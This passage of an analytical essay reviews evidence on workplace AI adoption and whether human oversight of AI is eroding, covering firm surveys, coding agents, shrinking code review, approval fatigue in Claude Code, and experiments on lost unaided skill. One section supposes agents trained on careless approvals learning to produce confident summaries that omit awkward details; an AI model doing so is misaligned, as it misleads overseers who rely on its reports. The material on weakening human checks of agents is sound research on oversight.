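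The Census Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share was 24.2 percent in the next survey and 25.0 percent in the one after, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) puts Latvian adoption at 18.5 percent, up 6.3 points. Finnish and Latvian firms can buy much the same models, so model capability cannot explain the threefold gap. The mix of firm sizes may explain part of it, since 63 percent of large Latvian firms use AI but only 15 percent of small ones. The gap also fits Narayanan and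 Kapoor's view that the speed of diffusion depends more on organizations than on models.

### Why the figures differ

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms in a Census supplement used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The share of firms is lower because it counts every firm equally, and the firms using AI were larger on average.

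Surveys of workers give even higher figures. Allen reports that about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives a figure of 33 percent for August 2024. If the firm and worker surveys covered the same workforce and the same period, at least 9 percent of workers would have been using AI at firms that reported no use. Differences between the surveys probably account for some of that gap. Some of it may also come from employees who use chatbots without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form. A firm cannot oversee AI use it doesn't know about, so this part of the gap matters more for gradual disempowerment than its size suggests.

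Surveys of executives give the highest estimates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms were using AI. In a McKinsey survey cited in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use in at least one business function. More than a third of those respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

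Ramp's rate covers its own customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as a share of "all businesses". FRED Blog also lists what payment records miss, including free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the old Census question confused respondents and ignored internal work such as finance and sales. The Census rate jumped after the Bureau broadened the question, which supports Ramp on that point.

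### How much work people hand over

Counts of workplace AI users include both employees who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email twice a year and those who give an agent a day's programming. By Gallup's figures, use has become more regular as well as more common. Daily users rose from about a fifth of all workplace users in 2023 to about three-tenths in August 2026.

Most firms still make limited use of AI. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions covered. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In May 2026, only 14 percent of employees at organizations that had implemented AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

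Spending is much more uneven than use. Kharazian reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1 percent of firms spent a median of $10,200, more than 600 times as much. That top 1 percent, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, accounts for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because firms were deploying service chatbots. A national average therefore combines a few firms that may be delegating a lot to AI with a very large number that have barely begun.

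Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, measured business AI use in tokens, the units of text that models process. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. If agents were working around the clock, it would be about 14 percent. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The weekly pattern is good evidence that they start it, but weak evidence of supervision. An employee can set an agent to work on a weekday and accept whatever it produces, and an unsupervised customer service agent would still be busiest when customers are.

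### Agents in software

Software developers have probably gone furthest in handing whole tasks to AI, which became possible only recently. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) distinguishes tools that suggest code, which a developer has to read, place and run, from agents that edit files, run tests and correct their own errors. In late 2023, the best model solved 1.96 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in code repositories. By May 2025, the best model solved more than 70 percent of the tasks in a human-validated version. Widely used coding agents arrived only between those dates, so workplace evidence from 2023 and most of 2024 concerns assistance and reveals little about what happens when people delegate entire tasks.

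Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) in more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In projects with at least one commit attributable to AI, such commits rose from 1.6 percent of activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, excluding automated bots.

The share across all projects would be lower, because the calculation leaves out projects with no visible AI commits. But many agents leave few or no traces, which biases the count downward. A search for Claude Code's own account name found 28,154 commits, while a combination of methods found 850,157. OpenAI's Codex barely appears in commits, yet it leads by a wide margin in pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). A commit that credits an agent also does not show how much of the work the agent did.

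Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the month when a developer first visibly used the coding agent Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some developers may have adopted the agent because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu do not claim that it caused the whole increase.

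Even so, the finding suggests a form of dependence that the models of skill loss leave out. A Python programmer who uses an agent to ship a program in Rust has lost no skill, but may be unable to maintain that program alone. The more such programs a firm accumulates, the harder it would be for the firm to give up the agent. In Quispe and Xu's model, developers still specify and verify the agent's work, but the language counts do not measure how carefully they do it.

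Outside software, the Anthropic Economic Index classifies people's use of Claude models as automation, where they hand over a whole task, or augmentation, where they work on it with the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses these categories to compare occupations. The categories are an imperfect guide to human control, because a lawyer who delegates an entire contract may check every clause, while one who spends an hour going back and forth with the model may accept all its suggestions.

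### Whether anyone stops

Reversible diffusion predicts that some firms will try AI, find that it isn't worth the money and drop it without much trouble. The adoption rates above cannot confirm this because they are net figures. The Census share rose by about 8 percentage points in a year, which could mean that 8 percent of firms started using AI and none stopped, or that 15 percent started and 7 percent stopped. Each firm on the Census panel answers every twelve weeks, so the Bureau could link a firm's answers over time and count how many firms stopped. It would have to allow for occasional users, since a firm that used AI only for its quarterly reports might seem to stop and restart several times a year.

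Apparent declines in AI use have so far been brief or hard to interpret. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management charted Census data showing that AI use at firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14 percent to about 12 percent. Willison's update a year later showed use at these firms rising from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October, under the broader survey question. The earlier dip may have been real, but it did not last. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also mentions recent work in which workplace adoption reversed, although Gallup's figures kept rising through August 2026.

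Commit counts for coding tools can mislead in the same way. Khosravani and Mockus list a 54 percent fall in commits by Devin, an early coding agent, but warn that the periods they compare differ in length. The earlier period covers about twelve months and the later one five, so the monthly rate rose slightly, from about 18,000 commits to about 20,000. Another tool, Aider, appeared to decline during 2025 when they searched commit messages but held steady when they searched author names. Even a real decline in one tool might only mean that developers had switched to another.

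Configuration files, which tell an agent how to behave in a project, can overstate AI use because they stay in place after people stop using the agent. About 64 percent of projects with such files for Claude also had commits that showed Claude had been used. The other 36 percent may have used it without leaving traces or may have stopped using it.

Lower spending on AI does not show that firms are abandoning it. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell by 21 percent in a single month, and that engineering teams were spending less than at their summer peak even as their use kept rising. Rehiring after job cuts does not show that a firm has given up AI either, since it can take people back and keep the software.

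The adoption record therefore leaves open how many firms have stopped using AI and how hard they found it.

### Do holdouts fall behind?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms that keep close human control will lose out to firms that delegate. If managers generally believed this, most firms without AI would be planning to get it soon. In the Census surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI, and only 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. The great majority of firms without AI therefore did not expect to adopt it within six months.

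More businesses adopted AI than had planned to, and adoption reached 25 percent by November 2026. The additional adopters may have been responding to rivals or to cheaper and better models, but they made up only a few percent of all businesses.

Firms compete mainly within their own industry, so these averages could hide strong pressure in particular industries. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, against about 14 percent in retail. Among the largest firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI, according to Bonney and colleagues. If competition forces firms anywhere to delegate work to AI, it probably does so among these firms. But rivals may also adopt AI at the same time because a good model has just come out, so a cluster of adopters does not show that they are reacting to one another.

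There is only weak evidence that firms that adopt AI do better. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms used AI more, but nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The most likely explanation for this link is that well-run firms adopt new technology earlier.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that labor productivity and AI adoption rose together between 2021 and 2025. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which are quite different from giving office work to a language model. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) combined Ramp's payment data with workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms and found that adopters' employment grew by 10 percent. However, growing firms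 may be more willing to buy new tools. The result also doesn't show whether adopters took business from firms without AI or whether their markets were expanding.

None of these studies compares firms that strictly check AI's work with firms that don't, so they cannot test the prediction that careful firms fall behind less careful ones even when their work is equally good.

### Productivity, fear and investors

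Adoption surveys don't distinguish firms that buy AI to save money from those that buy it because they fear their rivals or want to impress investors. The motive affects how easily adoption can be reversed. A firm that adopted AI because it was useful should cut back if the tools get worse or more expensive. A firm that adopted it out of fear may keep a system it would rather drop until its competitors drop theirs, which would make adoption hard to reverse even if nobody had lost any skill. Spending meant to please investors could end when they lose interest.

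The case for real gains is strongest in software. Engineering teams dominate AI spending, and agents can now complete tasks they couldn't in 2023. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers undid 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. This suggests good quality, unless developers reviewed the agent's work less closely.

Across the wider economy, employees and executives report different effects of AI on productivity. Gallup found that 65 percent of employees in organizations with AI thought it had improved their productivity. They and the executives who saw no effect on their firms could both be right if the time saved is small or goes into work that doesn't raise output. People may also overestimate how much time a pleasant tool saves them.

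The same executives who had seen no effect so far predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Either fear or optimism could lead a manager to buy AI before it has paid off. The median firm in Ramp's data spends only $16 per employee a month, so neither motive needs to be strong.

Some of the pressure on employees comes from their managers. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to explain why AI could not do the work. A mandate like this can raise recorded use whether or not the tools help, so high adoption under it is poor evidence that they are useful. Continued use after the employer withdrew the mandate would be better evidence.

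Employees don't always use the AI their organization installs. In August 2026, 49 percent of employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, but only 32 percent used it a few times a week or more. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were 1.7 times as likely to use it that often. Gallup considers manager support the strongest driver of adoption, though managers may also be more supportive where AI already works well.

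Pressure from investors should be easiest to find among the venture-backed companies that make up most of the top 1 percent of AI spenders. Their spending is consistent with such pressure, but they also write a lot of software, where AI is most useful. Comparing them with self-funded companies that do the same work would help separate the two explanations. If a company's AI spending jumped after a funding round while its workload stayed the same, investors would be a likely cause.

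### Anthropic's delay

A decision by Anthropic seems to count against the claim that competition leaves firms no choice. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

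So a leading developer can slow down voluntarily, at least for a while, though it is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by doing so. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A developer could easily take a precaution that slows progress so little even under strong competition. But the estimate does not cover the 14-day wait or the effect on sales, and Anthropic could still lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late.

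Amodei's proposals for legislation are better evidence that the pressure is real. They would make frontier labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted alone. A company under competitive pressure would accept a long wait if its rivals had to wait too, but only a short one by itself. The two waits may also differ because Anthropic's is a trial that applies to every new frontier model, while the proposed rule would apply only after a large jump in capability.

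The case is also unusual because AI developers compete to have the best model. An insurer deciding whether to let a model settle claims probably loses much less than a developer would by waiting six weeks. A harder test for developers will come if a rival releases a clearly better model and Anthropic has to decide whether to keep its 14-day wait.

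## Whether people check AI work less than they did

Most of the evidence on how people check AI's work comes from software development. Developers now look at a smaller share of what AI produces than they did in early 2025, but it is much less clear whether more mistakes get through as a result.

Declining oversight can mean that people make fewer checks, check less effectively or become less able to check. Suppose an accountant reviews 100 tax returns that an AI system has prepared. The accountant might open only 40 of them, or open all 100 but glance only at the totals. An accountant who has not prepared a return for years might read every line and still miss a mistake because they have forgotten the rule it breaks. More time could allow an accountant to open the remaining returns, but it would not help them remember the rule.

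Researchers have named some of the causes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue happens when people click "approve" so often that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving," as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a system becomes able to do more, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails.

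### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users take shortcuts, such as trusting whatever sounds fluent, and get out of practice at the underlying work.

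Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. Such work would then make users even more careless.

Their position paper argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. Much of that research concerns older automation, including a 1995 study of operators who had fallen "out of the loop" and a 2017 study of how clinicians respond to repeated alerts. One brain-activity study involves language models, but its participants were writing essays. The cited evidence closest to workplace use of language models is a 2026 study of experienced developers using coding agents, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu. Passi is also an author of the position paper. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide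 to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

These shortcuts show how developers check an agent's work, but not whether they used to check more carefully. The evidence also doesn't separate the effect of overseeing AI from that of using it. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who mainly review an agent's work with people who use AI just as much but review little.

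Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. Records of how people supervise agents as they gain experience partly support both sides.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

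Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts to when it stops.)

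Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving every step and watch for moments when they need to intervene. That is plausible, and it supports the view that people adapt. But some of the increase in interruptions may occur because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32 percent of interruptions, and in another 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

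People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks done through its programming interface, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step is less practical.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence on whether the approvals work. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so that rate is not alarming by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt partway through each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

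This is close to the test for "rubber-stamping" that the AI safety forum post on measuring disempowerment proposed, and the result is strong evidence that the approvals offered little protection. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing manual approvals with an automated check.

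That check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, so the number of human checks will keep falling by design. If the blocked commands are typical, users will be safer. They will also rely on one company's models to do the work and to decide which actions are too risky. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

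Users are far less passive about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code proposes. They may often just prefer a different approach, so a rejection does not mean they found an error. But the rate suggests that many people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny still decide what the agent works on. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is mainly about losing that kind of influence.

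### Code review under growing volume

The most detailed workplace record comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

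| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The main cause was the growing number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

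People at the company probably did more reviewing in total than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number with some human review rose from 89 to about 210, and the number with none rose from 11 to about 100.

The same figures suggest that to restore the old rate of written comments at the new volume, reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now. The company could hire more reviewers or accept slower output, so the change is reversible. But reversing it has become harder as AI use has grown, as a ratchet requires, even if no reviewer has lost any skill. The company has also adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm and puts no limit on AI spending, so review has probably declined less at most other firms.

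Reviewers in open-source projects became more lenient toward AI agents in particular. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over about seven months of 2025. They approved 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. By contrast, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June.

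Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers comment mainly when they want something changed. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were as careful as ever. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have gotten better code by learning to give the agents better instructions.

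### Checking hard and missing the error

Experiments can measure how effective checks are because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 Python programmers to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automated check caught in two, and contained an error that the check missed in two.

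Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 percent. They did some checking beyond the required automated check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. They investigated a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the error in 35, and understood what the evidence meant in 30.

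In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A person has to understand the task well enough to guess how it might go wrong before they can think of that test.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. How well people check AI's work may therefore depend mostly on how well they know that kind of work.

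Participants were also poor judges of their own checking. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the hidden error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore have learned very little by asking staff whether they had checked the AI's work properly.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about their habits. Most of the habits they described were sensible, such as checking more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the AI do well. Some knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work. But one said of being really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", and others noticed a lapse only after something had gone wrong.

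Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks immediately after a visible failure. When one task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is merely suggestive. If the pattern holds, AI that rarely fails will be especially hard to supervise, because each success will undo some of the caution from the last failure.

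### Checking and errors together

A decline in checking is evidence of a ratchet only if errors have not fallen as fast. A proper test needs records from the same workplace over several years, showing how thoroughly people check AI's work and how many errors it contains. No such records appear to exist, though a few sources come close.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell by 39 percent, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have checked less because Claude Code made fewer errors, but the doubling alone doesn't show how much failures fell. If the success rate rose from 20 to 40 percent, failures fell by a quarter, which is less than the fall in interventions, but if it rose from 40 to 80 percent, they fell by two-thirds. The intervention figures also cover all sessions,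 not just those with the hardest tasks.

The company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to providing data on both human review and code faults over time. As human review thinned, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes made after merging. This favors reversible diffusion, because less human checking did not visibly let more faulty code through per change. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old human reviews may have caught little.

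But developers can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and an error may go unnoticed for months. At April 2026 usage levels, bug-fixing pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing mistakes made by AI.

Evidence from companies that sell software for monitoring developers is less reassuring. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) used two years of data on 22,000 developers and reports that bugs, incidents and rework are rising faster than output, with bugs per developer up 54 percent. The data cover only organizations that use Faros' platform, and Faros sells tools for managing these problems. But the sample is much larger than a single company's, and the results give a reason to doubt that flat error rates are typical.

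Reviewers at some firms seem to filter out a lot of AI code. In *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, Lines discusses data from the software company LinearB in which AI-assisted pull requests merged at less than half the rate of human-written ones. He and his colleagues found no such gap at their own company. Reviewers at other firms may be stricter, or developers there may start more AI-assisted changes that they never intend to finish.

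Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of the sessions in auto mode. Harm was therefore less common in the sessions with fewer human checks, though users may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

### When skipping checks suits the worker

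A person can skip checks without being tired or biased. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and verify the result. The worker succeeds with probability $p_w$ at a cost of $C_w$, and the AI succeeds with probability $p_a$ at almost no cost. Success is worth $b_W$ to the worker, and failure costs them $\ell_W$. With verification effort $s$, the worker catches a fraction $\phi(s)$ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks. Once the worker has handed over a task, checking it is worthwhile only if, for some $s$,

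$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b_W+\ell_W)\,p_w - C_w\big]\,\phi(s) > C_v(s),$$

where $C_v(s)$ is the cost of verifying. The left side multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the gain from redoing the task and by the chance of noticing the error.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, and doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort. A worker who is good at spotting errors hands the task to AI, catches about 59 percent of its mistakes and raises the overall success rate to about 80 percent. A worker who is only a tenth as good at spotting errors also hands the task to AI but doesn't check its work, because checking would gain them too little, and the success rate falls to 65 percent. This worker is still better off, because the saved effort outweighs their share of the extra failures, but their employer is worse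 off.

In the model, workers who are worse at spotting errors check less, and below a certain level of ability checking drops abruptly to zero. Huang and colleagues keep each worker's ability fixed, so the model does not predict a decline over time. But if long use of AI makes people worse at spotting errors, some might go from careful checking to none without any change in the AI or in their motives.

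In the model, the weaker checker would do the task by hand if they gained and lost as much from the outcome as the employer does. Employers could bring staff's incentives closer to their own by holding staff more responsible for errors, so the loss of oversight in the example does not have to be permanent.

### Outside software

Evidence from other kinds of work is limited. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 participants, mostly computing students, an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each of seven videos, participants said whether they would reject AI, use it and verify its output, or delegate fully for a similar task.

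Participants chose verification in 58.7 percent of cases and full delegation in about 12 percent. Even when they gave the system the highest trust rating, they chose verification more often than full delegation. But the odds of a more hands-off choice rose by about 22 percent with each further task, after controlling for trust, so people may delegate more just because they get used to a system. Participants in groups that saw deliberately wrong answers were less willing to delegate, which suggests that they responded to errors. However, the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

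These were statements about what people intended to do on a future task. In the coding experiments, people who tried to check often missed the error, so an intention to check is a poor predictor of whether someone will catch an error.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment in conversations with AI, covers private life more than work. Two of its authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". The researchers used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. The most common severe rating, for potential to distort beliefs, applied to fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

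The study's rise over time comes from conversations on which users submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, a different and less representative set. The rise was most pronounced after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute it to the models. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people in general have become more deferential.

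Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' concern about training on approval, since people may reward an AI system for taking over judgments they would otherwise make themselves. It also means employers cannot assume that satisfied users are supervising the AI well.

### Oversight added back

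If the decline in checking is reversible, some checking should be coming back, and some laws now push in that direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as requiring effective human oversight of high-risk systems by people who can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override the system. But an employer can appoint an overseer far more easily than it can make sure the overseer notices mistakes.

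Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to make such a duty meaningful. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the AI's, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and regularly practice the underlying task without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in the AI's output and retrain or rest reviewers who miss them. Results from several years of these tests would supply much of the missing record of checking and errors. The tests would also be a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use them to judge employees' performance.

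There is little evidence so far that employers have restored human checks on a large scale. Ford brought back quality engineers, but the company that He and colleagues studied closed most of its review gap with more AI. Nobody seems to have published a record of human review before and after a firm tightened its rules.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, checking improved quickly. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28 percent of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51 percent after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they more often recognized what the checks revealed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Still, at least some participants were able to check better than they had been. That improvement would be much harder to achieve in an office whose staff had lost the skill to do the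 work themselves.

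## What experiments show about unaided skill after AI use

People who have just used AI often do worse without it than people who worked unaided throughout. Randomized experiments have found this in arithmetic, reading comprehension and programming, although one experiment with a business problem found no harm. These experiments gave people AI for minutes rather than months, so they mostly show missed practice or reduced effort. The main evidence that established professionals lose skill comes from doctors in Poland, but studies in Norway and Japan did not find the same decline.

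### Taking the AI away

A withdrawal test is an experiment or event in which people used to working with AI lose access to it. Researchers usually split people randomly into two groups and give one group AI for a series of tasks, then take it away and have both groups do the same task without it. Without that last step, researchers couldn't tell how much of a good result came from the person and how much from the AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be less skilled or less motivated to begin with. Withdrawal can also happen by accident, as when a call center's AI assistant goes down, but then there is rarely a randomly assigned comparison group.

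A low unaided score can mean that people have lost a skill, never acquired it, or still have it but give up sooner. A bookkeeper who reconciled accounts by hand for ten years and can no longer do it has lost the skill, while a trainee who has only approved the software's reconciliations never learned it. Another bookkeeper might still know how to reconcile accounts but give up after five minutes because the software is much faster.

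To show that people have lost skill, researchers have to know how well the same people did before they used AI. The cause of a decline in performance also affects how easily people could go back to working without AI. People often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and someone who has only stopped trying may just need a reason to try.

### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, with 1,222 online participants. In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems, preloaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment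 added a pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

| Final problems, done without AI | Solved by former AI users | Solved by controls | Skipped by former AI users | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

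The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, which removed people who were weak at fractions from the control group. Equally weak people in the AI group could stay in by copying answers. When they used a pretest to exclude people instead, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment also had a pretest and still found a 13-point gap, though its analysis included only 168 people.

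Participants either solved, skipped or wrongly answered each problem, so we can also use the table to estimate roughly how much of each gap came from giving up. In the reading experiment, skipping accounts for about 7 of the 13 points and wrong answers for about 6. The split is also close to even in both fractions experiments.

The AI group probably had less practice or had become less willing to make an effort, since people are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder and they become more likely to turn to AI again. If so, each use of AI would make a person's reliance on it harder to reverse. The paper presents its results as "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment.

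The experiments measured whether people skipped problems but not whether they became keener to use AI afterward, so they don't establish a self-reinforcing loop. Skipping didn't reduce participants' pay, whereas an employee who gives up on a task usually has to explain why. The researchers also tested people immediately, and acknowledge they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

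### A business problem with no harm afterward

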